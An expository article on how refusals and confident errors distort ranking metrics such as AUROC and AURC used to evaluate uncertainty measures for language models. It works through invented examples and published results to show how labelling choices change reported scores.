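# Confident errors, refusals and ranking metrics in the evaluation of uncertainty measures

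## Confidence scores, refusals and the metrics that rank them

Uncertainty quantification for large language models means assigning each answer a number that indicates how likely the answer is to be right. These models write fluently whether or not the content is true, so the wording of an answer does little to help readers spot mistakes. A good confidence score makes mistakes easier to spot, so an operator can publish the answers that score well and pass the rest to a person.

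To compare methods of producing such scores, researchers run a model on questions with known answers, grade each response, and measure how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. This works when the model answers every question, but it can mislead when the model sometimes says "I don't know", as many do. Suppose two systems have confidence scores that separate right from wrong equally well among the answers they give, but system A answers every question and system B refuses a third of them at random. An evaluator who counts each refusal as a wrong answer with the lowest possible confidence will give B the better ranking score.

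### Three outcomes and two ways to withhold an answer

A model can respond to a factual question with a correct answer, a wrong answer or a refusal. Wen, Yao and colleagues tabulate these outcomes in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of research on withheld answers, and also consider whether the question should be answered at all. If annotators have marked a question as one that should not be answered, a model can only refuse it or get it wrong. The survey also covers models that decline dangerous requests, but "refusal" here means only that the model itself gives no answer because it lacks the knowledge.

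Sorting responses into these outcomes takes some judgement. Wen and colleagues give the example of a model that says it can't answer and then guesses. A keyword search would classify that response as a refusal and ignore the guess, which may be right. Some researchers use a second model or human annotators instead, which costs more.

Rejection differs from refusal in that the model does answer, but the operator or evaluator discards the answer because its confidence score falls below a threshold. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, draw the process as a pipeline in which the model answers, the system computes a score, and the user reads "I do not know" if the score is too low. The user sees the same words after a rejection as after a refusal. But the evaluator still has the rejected answer and its score, and can grade the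 answer or restore it by lowering the threshold. Neither is possible after a refusal, because the model gave no answer.

How often a model refuses depends on its training and its prompt. Wen and colleagues describe a training recipe that replaces a model's wrong or uncertain responses with "I don't know" and fine-tunes the model on the result. They cite two teams who found that this kind of fine-tuning makes models more conservative and produces more mistaken refusals. A line in the prompt such as "Answer the question only if answerable" can also change the behaviour. So two versions of one model may refuse at very different rates even if the same method computes their confidence scores. "Abstention" is the general word for withholding an answer, whether by refusal or by rejection.

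### Where confidence scores come from

The confidence scores that need the least computation use token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the probability of the whole answer, given the question. This product shrinks as answers get longer. Four tokens at 0.9 each give 0.66, and ten give 0.35. Length normalisation averages the logarithms of the token probabilities instead, so both answers get the same score. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, note that these scores often perform on a par with ones that need much more computation. However, they mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about content. "10 cents" and "$0.10"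 are the same answer (an example from Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026), but the model divides its probability between the two phrasings, so each may look doubtful even when the amount is not in doubt.

Another approach is to prompt the model to state its confidence in an answer, usually as a number from 0 to 100. This requires only text output, so it works with commercial models whose internals are closed. A related method, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is correct and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. Stated numbers tend to be too high, but this matters less for ranking, since a model that assigns 95 to its good answers and 90 to its bad ones still puts them in the right order.

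Agreement among repeated samples gives a third kind of score, and semantic entropy is its best-known form. It rests on the idea that a model which lacks an answer will tend to produce a different one each time. The computation goes as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with enough randomness in the sampling for the answers to vary. Xia and colleagues drew 20 samples per question, besides the answer they graded.
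2. Group the samples by meaning. Two samples belong together if each entails the other, as judged by a small language-inference model or by a general-purpose one.
3. Give each group a probability p. The original version sums the probabilities of the group's members. A simpler version, for closed models, takes the share of samples that fall in the group.
4. Compute the entropy, −Σ p ln p, over the groups.

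If ten samples fall into groups of six, three and one by meaning, their semantic entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. Ten samples with one meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give ln 10, about 2.30. Higher entropy means more uncertainty, so the confidence score is the entropy with its sign reversed. Semantic entropy is calculated for the question, so two different answers to the same question get the same value. Some papers use a different formula. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) gives a version that averages −ln p over the groups without weighting by each group's probability p, which produces different values from the same samples. The main drawback of semantic entropy is the computation it requires, because every extra sample is another run of the model.

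The remaining methods train a classifier on the model's internal activations, the vectors of numbers it computes while producing each token. SAPLMA trains a small neural network on activations from one layer to distinguish true statements from false ones. Semantic entropy probes are linear classifiers trained on activations to predict whether semantic entropy would be high or low, which avoids repeated sampling. A trained classifier needs only one run of the model per answer, but this approach requires training labels and access to the model's internals. Kang and colleagues also warn that such classifiers may not transfer well to other subjects or models.

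### AUROC as a comparison of pairs

Every metric below relies on graded answers, and researchers must choose how to grade them. Exact string matching would mark "10 cents" wrong if the answer key has "$0.10". A language model used as a judge handles paraphrase but has its own biases. According to Liang and colleagues, papers in this field use different grading rules and then compare the results as if the rules were the same.

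The most widely reported metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, the evaluator moves a threshold through all the confidence scores and plots the share of correct answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The area under that curve has a simpler meaning. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen error, with ties counted as one half:

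AUROC = (pairs with the correct answer on top + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (number of correct answers × number of errors)

In an invented example, four answers are correct, with confidence scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, and two are wrong, with scores of 0.80 and 0.30. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives 4 × 2 = 8 pairs. The error at 0.30 scores below all four correct answers, so four pairs are in the right order. The error at 0.80 scores below the correct answers at 0.95 and 0.90 but above those at 0.70 and 0.60, which adds two more. AUROC is therefore 6/8, or 0.75. If the second error had scored 0.90 instead, it would have been below only one correct answer and tied with another. A tie counts as half a pair, so AUROC would have been 5.5/8, or 0.69. Ties are common when a score can take few values, as with semantic entropy computed from a handful of samples.

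An uninformative score gets an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect one gets 1. Kang and colleagues tested a range of methods on two older models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the AUROC of five of these methods on trivia questions (TriviaQA) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). MARS is a token-probability score that gives more weight to the tokens that answer the question.

| Confidence score | Llama 3 8B, trivia | Llama 3 8B, maths | GPT-4o-mini, trivia | GPT-4o-mini, maths |
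|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARS (token probability) | 0.763 | 0.730 | 0.792 | 0.735 |
| Stated confidence | 0.759 | 0.579 | 0.836 | 0.652 |
| P(True) | 0.727 | 0.654 | 0.772 | 0.833 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.813 | 0.735 |
| SAPLMA (activations) | 0.850 | 0.815 | not applicable | not applicable |

SAPLMA scores highest where it applies, as Kang and colleagues expected of a method trained on labelled data. The order of the other four methods changes from column to column. For GPT-4o-mini, stated confidence is the best of the four on trivia and the worst on mathematics. The gaps are often small. Stated confidence beats semantic entropy by 0.023 on GPT-4o-mini's trivia answers, so a counting rule that shifted AUROC by a few hundredths could reverse their order.

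AUROC compares correct answers with errors in pairs, so it does not depend directly on how many there are of each. A model that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 40% of the time can both have an AUROC of 0.75. Liang and colleagues consider this an advantage on a fixed set of questions, but they find the metric misleading once a confidence cut-off has removed part of the set. At that point in their experiments, they switch to the area under the precision–recall curve. Refusals, like a cut-off, can change which answers are left to compare.

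### Coverage, selective risk and the area under their curve

AUROC does not measure how many mistakes reach the user, so evaluators also use coverage and selective risk. Coverage is the share of all questions that receive an answer, and it falls equally whether the model refuses or the operator rejects the answer. Selective risk is the error rate among the remaining answers. An operator who raises the confidence threshold accepts lower coverage in the hope of lower selective risk.

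The risk–coverage curve plots this exchange. The evaluator sorts the answers by confidence, keeps only the top one, then the top two, and so on, and computes the selective risk at each step. For the same six answers:

| Answers kept | Score of the last one added | Its grade | Coverage | Errors kept | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | correct | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | correct | 2/6 | 0 | 0 |
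| 3 | 0.80 | wrong | 3/6 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.70 | correct | 4/6 | 1 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.60 | correct | 5/6 | 1 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.30 | wrong | 6/6 | 2 | 0.333 |

AURC is the area under this curve, and lower is better. With evenly spaced steps, it is the average of the risks in the last column: (0 + 0 + 0.333 + 0.250 + 0.200 + 0.333) ÷ 6 = 0.186. The curve jumps when the error at 0.80 is included, then falls as correct answers are added. That error still counts in every later risk, and a newer metric called AUGRC changes this weighting.

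Some papers instead report the area under the accuracy–rejection curve (AUARC). This curve plots the accuracy of the retained answers against the share of answers rejected. Accuracy is one minus the error rate, and the share rejected is one minus coverage, so this is the risk–coverage curve with both axes reversed. Liang and colleagues give the relation as AURC = 1 − AUARC and treat the two metrics as containing the same information. A higher AUARC is better, and for the six answers it is 0.814.

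Unlike AUROC, both areas depend heavily on the model's accuracy. With four correct answers and two errors, even a perfect ordering has an AURC of 0.089, because it must eventually include the errors. A random ordering averages 0.333, which is the error rate. The observed 0.186 means little without these two values, which would be different for a model with a different error rate.

Results from Xia and colleagues show that AUROC and AUARC can rank scores in opposite orders when the tasks differ. On a translation task, perplexity (a length-normalised token-probability score) had an AUROC of 0.479, slightly worse than chance, and an AUARC of 0.789. On a task of writing email subject lines, a score based on the similarity of sampled responses had a higher AUROC, 0.593, but an AUARC of only 0.439. Perplexity was the less informative score but had a much higher AUARC because the model did much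 better at translation. Comparing AURC or AUARC across models or datasets therefore mixes the quality of the score with the quality of the answers.

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) is meant to remove the effect of the error rate. It places the observed area on a scale where random ordering is 0 and perfect ordering is 1. For the six answers, the ratio is (0.333 − 0.186) ÷ (0.333 − 0.089), or about 0.60. The ratio can also be negative. One attention-based score that Kang and colleagues tested got −0.024 on the mathematics problems.

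### Ranking and calibration

These metrics use only the rank of a confidence score, not its value. Calibration concerns the value, so a calibrated score of 0.8 means that about 80% of the answers with that score are correct.

A score can rank perfectly and still be badly calibrated. Suppose the four correct answers had scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.96, and the two errors had 0.95 and 0.94. Every correct answer scores above every error, so AUROC is 1, and AURC reaches its lowest possible value of 0.089. But the average score is 0.965, while 67% of the answers are correct. Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, groups answers into bands by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands, weighted by the number of answers in each. All six answers fall in the band from 0.9 to 1.0, so the expected calibration error is about 0.30. An operator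 who took the scores literally and kept everything above 0.9 would publish both errors. Grading a sample first would lead the operator to set the threshold at 0.955, which excludes them.

Liang and colleagues point out that a score has no calibration error but is useless for ranking if it gives every answer the same value, equal to the model's overall accuracy. Its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie.

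Vashurin and colleagues treat calibration as a separate step. They consider raw scores good for ranking but confusing to users, so they use held-out data to fit a conversion to the range from 0 to 1. Conversions that preserve the order of the scores do not change AUROC. One method they describe sorts scores into bins and replaces each score with the average quality in its bin. This can change the order, so improving calibration may make the ranking worse.

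### Where refusals and confident errors come in

So far, every question has had an answer, a grade and a score. Suppose the model had refused the last of the six questions instead of answering it wrongly with a score of 0.30, and its other five answers were unchanged. AUROC stays at 0.75 if the evaluator counts the refusal as an error at the bottom of the ranking, and drops to 0.50 if the evaluator leaves the question out.

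The error at 0.80 is a confident error, meaning a wrong answer whose confidence score is as high as that of typical correct answers. It outranks two of the four correct answers in the example, so a threshold low enough to keep all four also keeps the error. Repeated sampling does not always reveal such errors. Liang and colleagues show a mathematics question on which a small model's sampled answers agree with one another but are wrong, so semantic entropy is low despite the error.

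## Counting refusals as errors

Many grading scripts have only two labels, correct and incorrect, and they count "I don't know" as incorrect because it doesn't match the expected answer. Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, marked a response correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it, and computed AUROC from those marks. This rule would mark "I don't know" wrong. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) used a language model to judge only whether the proposed answer meant the same as an expected one. The grader could answer only "yes" or "no", so a refusal would get a "no".

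Counting refusals as errors is reasonable for accuracy, since a refusal leaves the user without a correct answer. It causes trouble for AUROC because refusals add new pairs to the comparison, and these can be much easier or much harder to order correctly than the pairs of answers.

### AUROC as a weighted mean

Suppose a model gives C correct answers and W wrong answers and refuses R questions. If refusals count as errors, AUROC compares each correct answer with every wrong answer and with every refusal. That makes C × W pairs with a wrong answer in them and C × R pairs with a refusal. The "AUROC against wrong answers" is the share of the C × W pairs that are in the right order, and the "AUROC against refusals" is the same share for the C × R pairs, with ties counting one half as before. The number of pairs in the right order is then

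C × W × (AUROC against wrong answers) + C × R × (AUROC against refusals)

out of C × (W + R) pairs in all. C cancels, which leaves a weighted mean:

AUROC = (W × AUROC against wrong answers + R × AUROC against refusals) ÷ (W + R)

When refusals count as errors, the overall AUROC is the mean of the AUROC against refusals and the AUROC against wrong answers, weighted by the number of each. If every refusal has a lower confidence score than every correct answer, the AUROC against refusals is 1, and the overall AUROC moves closer to 1 as refusals make up a larger share of the errors.

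Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 correctly and 40 wrongly, and its confidence score has an AUROC of 0.70. A new version refuses 20 of the questions at random, which leaves on average 48 correct answers, 32 wrong answers and 20 refusals. Because the refusals are random, 70% of the 48 × 32 = 1,536 pairs of a correct and a wrong answer are still in the right order. Counting refusals as errors adds 48 × 20 = 960 pairs, all in the right order if the refusals have the lowest confidence scores. AUROC rises to (1,536 × 0.70 + 960) ÷ (1,536 + 960), or about 0.82, although the score is no better at ranking the answers.

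| Questions refused at random | Correct | Wrong | Refused | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 54 | 36 | 10 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 48 | 32 | 20 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0.91 |
| 90% | 6 | 4 | 90 | 0.99 |

At 50%, the model looks excellent by this measure but gives only 30 correct answers, half as many as before. A user who reads one of its answers is no more able than before to tell whether it is right.

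Counting refusals as errors also raises the AUROC of an uninformative score. If the confidence scores of the 80 answers were random numbers, the AUROC on those answers alone would be 0.50, but the AUROC with refusals counted as errors would still be (16 + 20) ÷ 52, or 0.69. A flag that only marks which responses are refusals would also get 0.69.

The same refusal rate raises AUROC more for a more accurate model, because refusals make up a larger share of its counted errors. A model with 90 correct answers, 10 wrong ones and an AUROC of 0.70 would reach 0.86 by refusing 10% of questions at random, while the 60/40 model would reach 0.77. Two models with equally good confidence scores and equal refusal rates can therefore differ in AUROC by about 0.09.

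In the 60/40 example, refusing just 5% of questions at random raises AUROC from 0.70 to 0.73. This increase is larger than the gap between stated confidence and semantic entropy in Kang and colleagues' trivia results for GPT-4o-mini.

Counting refusals as errors narrows the gap between two scores but preserves their order if both are computed on the same responses and both put the refusals at the bottom. With 32 wrong answers and 20 refusals, scores of 0.70 and 0.80 against wrong answers alone become 0.82 and 0.88. The order can change when the two scores rank refusals differently, or when comparing two models or prompts with different refusal rates.

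Which questions the model refuses also makes surprisingly little difference to the total AUROC. In the worst case, the 20 refusals replace only answers that would have been correct, leaving 40 correct answers, 40 wrong ones and 20 refusals. If the AUROC against wrong answers stays at 0.70, the total is (28 + 20) ÷ 60, or 0.80. In the best case, the refusals replace only wrong answers, and the total is (14 + 20) ÷ 40, or 0.85. The gain in the worst case is 0.10, two thirds of the 0.15 gain in the best case.

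### Where refusals land in the ranking

All of this assumes that refusals have the lowest confidence scores. Whether they do depends on how the score works, and the formula gives the consequence. Counting refusals as errors raises AUROC if the AUROC against refusals is higher than the AUROC against wrong answers, and lowers it otherwise. For the same invented model:

| Position of the refusals | AUROC against refusals | AUROC, 20% refused | AUROC, 50% refused |
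|---|---|---|---|
| Below every correct answer | 1 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Mixed in with the wrong answers | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Mixed in with the correct answers | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Above every correct answer | 0 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

Semantic entropy can put refusals at the top of the confidence ranking. If all ten samples for a question read "I don't know", the entropy is 0, and the method treats the model as certain. Some correct answers will also have an entropy of 0 and tie with the refusals. If 40% of correct answers do, the AUROC against refusals is 0.20, and the total for the 20% case is 0.51, which is about chance.

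The result is different if the model refuses in only some of the samples. Six refusals and four different answers have an entropy of 1.23, which is fairly high for ten samples. Differences in wording can also raise the entropy, because "I don't know" and "I can't find any record of that" may not entail each other, and a language-inference model may put them in separate groups. So semantic entropy could put a model's habitual refusals at the top of the ranking and its occasional ones near the bottom.

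Token probability has a similar weakness. A stock refusal is short and the model has produced it many times in training, so each token can be very likely once the phrase has begun. A four-token refusal at 0.98 per token has a total probability of 0.92, while a ten-token answer at 0.9 per token has 0.35. Length normalisation narrows the gap to 0.98 against 0.9, but the refusal still scores higher.

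There are few measurements of where real uncertainty scores rank refusals, and some of the evidence is indirect. In *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, Mason and Anand (2026) studied token entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. It detects errors fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.757 across their four model families combined. But they note that a model often fabricates with low entropy, while answers that draw on less common knowledge have higher entropy. A fluent fabrication can therefore rank as more confident than a correct but obscure answer. A stock refusal could too, because its wording is also easy to predict.

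*Safety Instincts* (2025) found low token entropy in refusals of dangerous requests. The entropy was low from the first tokens and stayed low, while responses that complied had higher and more variable entropy. The lowest values were on the tokens that describe the harm. This fits the idea that stock phrases are easy to predict. But safety training repeatedly reinforces these refusals, and the refusals at issue here, which come from a lack of knowledge, may be less fixed. The finding is therefore weak evidence that their entropy is also low.

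*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for the opposite position. The study recorded a model's activations after the end of each question, before the model generated any of its response. It then computed a direction as the difference between the average activations for questions the model went on to get right and for those it got wrong. A new question's score is its position along that direction. Some of the models answered "I don't know" without being prompted to, and those responses were associated with low scores.

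The wording of a refusal can't affect this score, because the score is computed before there is any wording. But the labels may explain part of the result. Responses were labeled either correct or incorrect, so "I don't know" counted as incorrect, and refusals helped to set the average for wrong answers. A direction that points away from refusals will give them low scores. To learn how refusals score without this effect, one would have to leave them out when computing the direction and score them afterwards.

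The claim that semantic entropy ranks repeated refusals as the most confident answers rests only on how the measure is calculated, because no measurement of this has turned up. Tomani and colleagues offer some indirect support, having found that training a model on human feedback made its responses less diverse and its confidence higher. Chat models have had this kind of training, so their refusals may well repeat from sample to sample.

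Other evaluators assign refusals a fixed confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asks questions with four options and assigns 25% confidence, the level of a random guess, to any response from which it can't extract one of the four letters. This includes both "I don't know" and policy refusals. Most of the refusals came from questions that asked the model to look up a word in a text, and most of those refusals were about copyright. A model may therefore know the word and still have its response ranked at the bottom. The rule also produces ties. Nearly all of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's responses had a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, so a refusal by that model would share its rank with a cluster of answers.

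*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) draws 100 responses to each question and uses the share that are not refusals as the confidence score. A question that the model always refuses gets 0, so it ranks at the bottom by definition.

Stated confidence may also refer to something other than knowing the answer. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests models on questions about a supplied text and has them attach a confidence level to every response, including refusals. When a model labels a refusal "very confident", the label expresses confidence that the text lacks the information. It should count as a low score for confidence in knowing the answer, but an evaluator who pools all the responses will rank it among the highest. Between 73% and 99% of all predictions in the benchmark were at the maximum level. If refusals follow the same pattern, most of them tie with most of the answers, and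 the AUROC against refusals is near 0.5.

### When a refusal is not an error

The choice of label can also reverse the effect. Research on hallucination (the fluent statement of falsehoods) often uses the same datasets and AUROC, but a benchmark may label responses by whether they contain a false claim instead of whether they are correct. "I don't know" would then not count as an error, because it makes no false claim.

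Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, studied how much such labels depend on the person or program that assigns them. They took 300 questions from three datasets and collected an answer to each from three small open models, for 900 answers in total. One annotator labelled all 900 and a second labelled 300 of them. They labelled an answer a hallucination if it contradicted the reference answer or contained a specific false detail, such as a wrong date or name. The guidelines give the example of a model that replies "I am not sure" when asked for the capital of France, which the annotators had to label as not a hallucination, however unhelpful it is. A vague or incomplete answer got the same label if it contained no specific falsehood.

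Valjakka and colleagues then had seven language models label the same answers with different prompts. One prompt defines a hallucination as any claim that the reference answer contradicts or doesn't support. It has no rule for refusals, so the grading model has to decide whether "I am not sure" makes a claim. Another prompt follows the annotators' guidelines step by step. If the response neither matches the reference nor conflicts with it, the grading model must check whether it is a refusal or an expression of uncertainty, and if so label it as not a hallucination. A longer version adds that when the reference answer is itself something like "I have no comment", a refusal is still acceptable and any confident, specific claim is a hallucination.

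The prompt changed the labels considerably. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, GPT-5-mini's agreement with the human labels rose from 0.53 with the first of these prompts to 0.76 with the step-by-step one for Llama 3 8B's answers, and from 0.19 to 0.63 for Mistral 7B's. Much of the disagreement came from correct answers with true extra details, which the stricter prompt penalised because the reference didn't mention them. Refusals were not the main reason. When the researchers removed the extra details, the share of sound answers that GPT-5-mini wrongly marked as hallucinations fell from 53% to 23%. The study therefore documents the rule for refusals but doesn't isolate its effect on a ranking metric.

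Most older papers used other rules. Valjakka and colleagues list several that scored an answer by its overlap with the reference, usually with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They counted answers scoring below 0.3 or 0.5 as hallucinations. "I don't know" shares no words with the reference answer "Paris", so it would count as a hallucination under these rules but not under the annotators' guidelines.

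To see what this does to AUROC, take the 48 correct answers, 32 wrong ones and 20 random refusals again. If refusals count as acceptable, they move to the other side of each pair, and the evaluator now checks whether they rank above the wrong answers:

AUROC = (48 × 0.70 + 20 × AUROC of refusals against wrong answers) ÷ 68

If the refusals are at the bottom, the last term is zero and AUROC is 33.6 ÷ 68, or 0.49. If they are at the top, it is 53.6 ÷ 68, or 0.79.

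| | Refusals at the bottom | Refusals at the top |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals count as errors | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Refusals count as acceptable | 0.49 | 0.79 |

The answers and their confidence scores are the same in all four cells. Leaving out the refusals would give 0.70. With correct calculations, one team could report that semantic entropy detects hallucinations well in a model that refuses often, while another could report that it fails to detect errors in the same model.

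Either label for a refusal can be justified. Mason and Anand define an honest system as one that answers when a question has a verifiable answer and abstains when it doesn't. This definition is sensible, but it makes refusals correct on some questions and errors on others, so a score that gives every refusal the same confidence must get some of them wrong.

### Zero confidence and AURC

Counting refusals as errors can improve a score's AUROC while making its AURC worse. In the invented model, counting 20 random refusals as errors raises the error rate from 40% to 52%, and the risk–coverage curve has to end at the new rate. When the refusals are placed at the bottom of the ranking, the worthless score, which orders the answers at random, improves in AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 but gets slightly worse in AURC, from 0.40 to 0.41.

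Counting refusals as errors also makes rejection look more useful than it is. Under this count, 48% of the model's 100 responses are correct. If the operator rejects the 20 refusals, the figure rises to 48 out of 80, or 60%. But the user would have read "I don't know" in those 20 cases anyway.

If the evaluator counts refusals as correct, their position in the confidence ranking matters far more. With randomly ordered answers, AURC is about 0.39 when 20 correct refusals are at the bottom and about 0.19 when they are at the top. Giving a correct refusal a confidence of zero is therefore the worst possible choice, because it puts the refusal at the bottom.

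Setiawan (2026) encountered this with real models in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, a study of systems that answer from passages fetched by a search engine. Each question comes with up to four sets of passages. Two contain the answer, though one of these also includes some irrelevant passages. The third lacks the answer. In the fourth, Setiawan edited one passage to support a wrong answer. The model should answer in the first two cases and abstain in the others. Setiawan tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters under five policies, and every response included a decision to answer or abstain and a confidence from 0 to 100.

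Three of the policies differ only in the prompt. The other two make the model answer a second time from memory, without any passages. One of these abstains if the two answers disagree, and the other abstains if a language-inference model finds that a passage contradicts the answer from memory. Both set the confidence to zero when they abstain because of such a conflict.

| Policy | Answered, misleading passages | Answered, all passages supportive | Mean AURC |
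|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.451 |
| Told to abstain if information is lacking | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0.434 |
| Told to reason about this first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 0.430 |
| Abstain if the two answers disagree | 13.3% | 33.4% | 0.451 |
| Abstain if a passage contradicts memory | 14.0% | 54.7% | 0.452 |

The last two policies were much better at not answering from misleading passages, but their mean AURC was no better than that of the policy that never mentioned abstaining. The results varied by case. For Llama 3.1 8B, the policy that compares two answers had an AURC of 0.402 on one dataset, better than the prompts, but 0.441 on the other, worse than the 0.392 from reasoning first.

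Setiawan attributes the poor averages to the zero confidence given to abstentions, and the definition of the metric supports that. An abstention counted as correct if the passages lacked the answer or were misleading, and as an error if they contained the answer. Zero confidence rightly moves the erroneous abstentions to the end of the curve, but it also moves the correct ones there, which leaves more of the model's mistakes near the front. The averages don't separate these two effects. They also reflect a real loss of correct answers, because the policy that compares answers abstained on about half of the questions that the model had answered correctly when given supportive passages and the plain instruction to abstain.

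The paper describes the zeroing rule inconsistently. In one place every abstention under these two policies gets a confidence of zero, and in another only abstentions caused by a conflict do. The calibration results fit the broader rule. When the answer was missing, the two policies had an expected calibration error of 0.950. Setiawan computed this error with the midpoint of each confidence band, which is 0.05 for the lowest band, so a response that counts as correct but has a confidence of zero contributes 1 − 0.05 = 0.95. An average of 0.950 means that nearly every response was of this kind, even though the models almost always abstained in these cases before any conflict could arise.

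### When the convention is harmless

Counting refusals as errors does no harm if the model would have answered the refused questions wrongly, because each refusal then gets the same label as the answer it replaced and belongs at the bottom of the ranking. In the best case above, where 20 refusals replaced 20 wrong answers, AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.85. That rise reflects real discrimination, but it comes from the model's refusals, so it is still a mistake to credit it to the confidence score.

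*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) measures this with "IDK precision", the share of "I don't know" responses where the model would otherwise have answered incorrectly. At a precision of 1, counting refusals as errors is harmless. If the model refuses at random, the precision equals its error rate, which is 0.40 in the example. To compute IDK precision, one has to find out what the model would have answered, for instance by telling it that it must answer.

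Setiawan's comparison of two prompts gives a rough idea of the precision in practice. With supportive passages, there were 378 cases in which a model answered under the prompt that didn't mention abstaining and abstained when told that it could. The earlier answer had been wrong in 205 of these cases and right in 173, so about 54% of the new abstentions replaced an error. About 43% of all answers under the first prompt were wrong, so the models were only a little more likely to abstain on questions they would have missed. The 54% may be too high, because the grading required an exact match and 134 of the 205 wrong answers shared at least one word with the right one.

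*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found a more extreme case by adding the option "Unknown" to questions that had an answer. On FLD, a set of logical deduction problems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose "Unknown" 42.4% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 78.4% to 53.0%. On FOLIO, another set of logic problems, it chose "Unknown" 19.4% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 87.0% to 75.4%. If the option changed nothing else, about 60% of the "Unknown" responses on each set replaced correct answers. On science questions (ARC), the model hardly used the option and its accuracy did not change. Counting refusals as errors can therefore do a lot of damage on one benchmark and none on another, even with the same model and prompt.

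Applying the formula to these figures requires an invented AUROC against wrong answers, here 0.70, because the paper's figures cover accuracy and abstention. After the change, the FLD results are 53.0% correct answers, 42.4% refusals and 4.6% wrong answers. AUROC would be (4.6 × 0.70 + 42.4) ÷ 47.0, or 0.97, if the refusals all ranked at the bottom by confidence, and 0.07 if they all ranked at the top. Adding one option to the prompt would therefore be enough to make the same confidence score look almost perfect or almost perfectly backwards, depending on where the refusals rank.

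Searches of the preprint literature found no study that measures this inflation directly by reporting a language model's AUROC on a standard benchmark with and without refusals, or at several refusal rates, so its size in published results is unknown. The obvious place to look for it is in comparisons between differently trained versions of a model. On trivia questions, Tomani and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for the base versions of Llama 2 and 0.85 for the versions trained on human feedback. If the trained versions refused more often, refusals could have widened or narrowed that difference, depending on where semantic entropy ranked them.

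A reader can correct a published figure if the paper gives the number of wrong answers and refusals and says how the refusals ranked. If the published AUROC is 0.815, with 32 wrong answers and 20 refusals all ranked at the bottom, the AUROC against wrong answers alone is (0.815 × 52 − 20) ÷ 32, or 0.70. If the refusals ranked no differently from the wrong answers, the AUROC stays at 0.815.

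## Leaving refusals out of the evaluation

The correction at the end of the previous section recovers the AUROC against wrong answers alone. An evaluator can get the same number directly by deleting every refusal first. This answered-only AUROC is not inflated by counting refusals as errors, but the model's refusals now determine which questions are in the test.

### Refusing the easy errors

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions, 60 of them correctly. Of its 40 errors, 20 are easy to detect because their confidence scores are lower than that of every correct answer. The other 20 are confident errors, whose scores have the same distribution as those of the correct answers. The score correctly orders all 60 × 20 = 1,200 pairs of a correct answer and an easy error, and half of the 1,200 pairs of a correct answer and a confident error, so its AUROC is 1,800 ÷ 2,400, or 0.75.

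Suppose a new version of the model refuses the 20 questions that led to the easy errors and answers the rest as before. Users still get all 60 correct answers and see half as many wrong ones, so refusing these questions was a good use of the model's uncertainty. But the 1,200 pairs that the score ordered perfectly are gone, and the answered-only AUROC of the remaining 80 answers is 0.50, which makes the score look useless.

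An operator could have got the same behaviour from the old model by rejecting its 20 lowest-scoring answers. The evaluator would still have those answers and would report an AUROC of 0.75.

The table compares this version with others that also refuse 20 questions. In the last column, refusals count as errors at the bottom of the ranking.

| Questions refused | Correct answers | Wrong answers | AUROC, answered only | AUROC, refusals as errors |
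|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 20 at random | 48 | 32 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| The 20 easy errors | 60 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| The 20 confident errors | 60 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 it would have got right | 40 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Random refusals leave the answered-only AUROC unchanged on average, because they remove the same share of correct answers, easy errors and confident errors. Users also lose 12 correct answers, which the metric does not reflect. Even a model that refuses 20 typical questions it would have answered correctly keeps its AUROC of 0.75, and so scores higher than the model that refuses only its easy errors.

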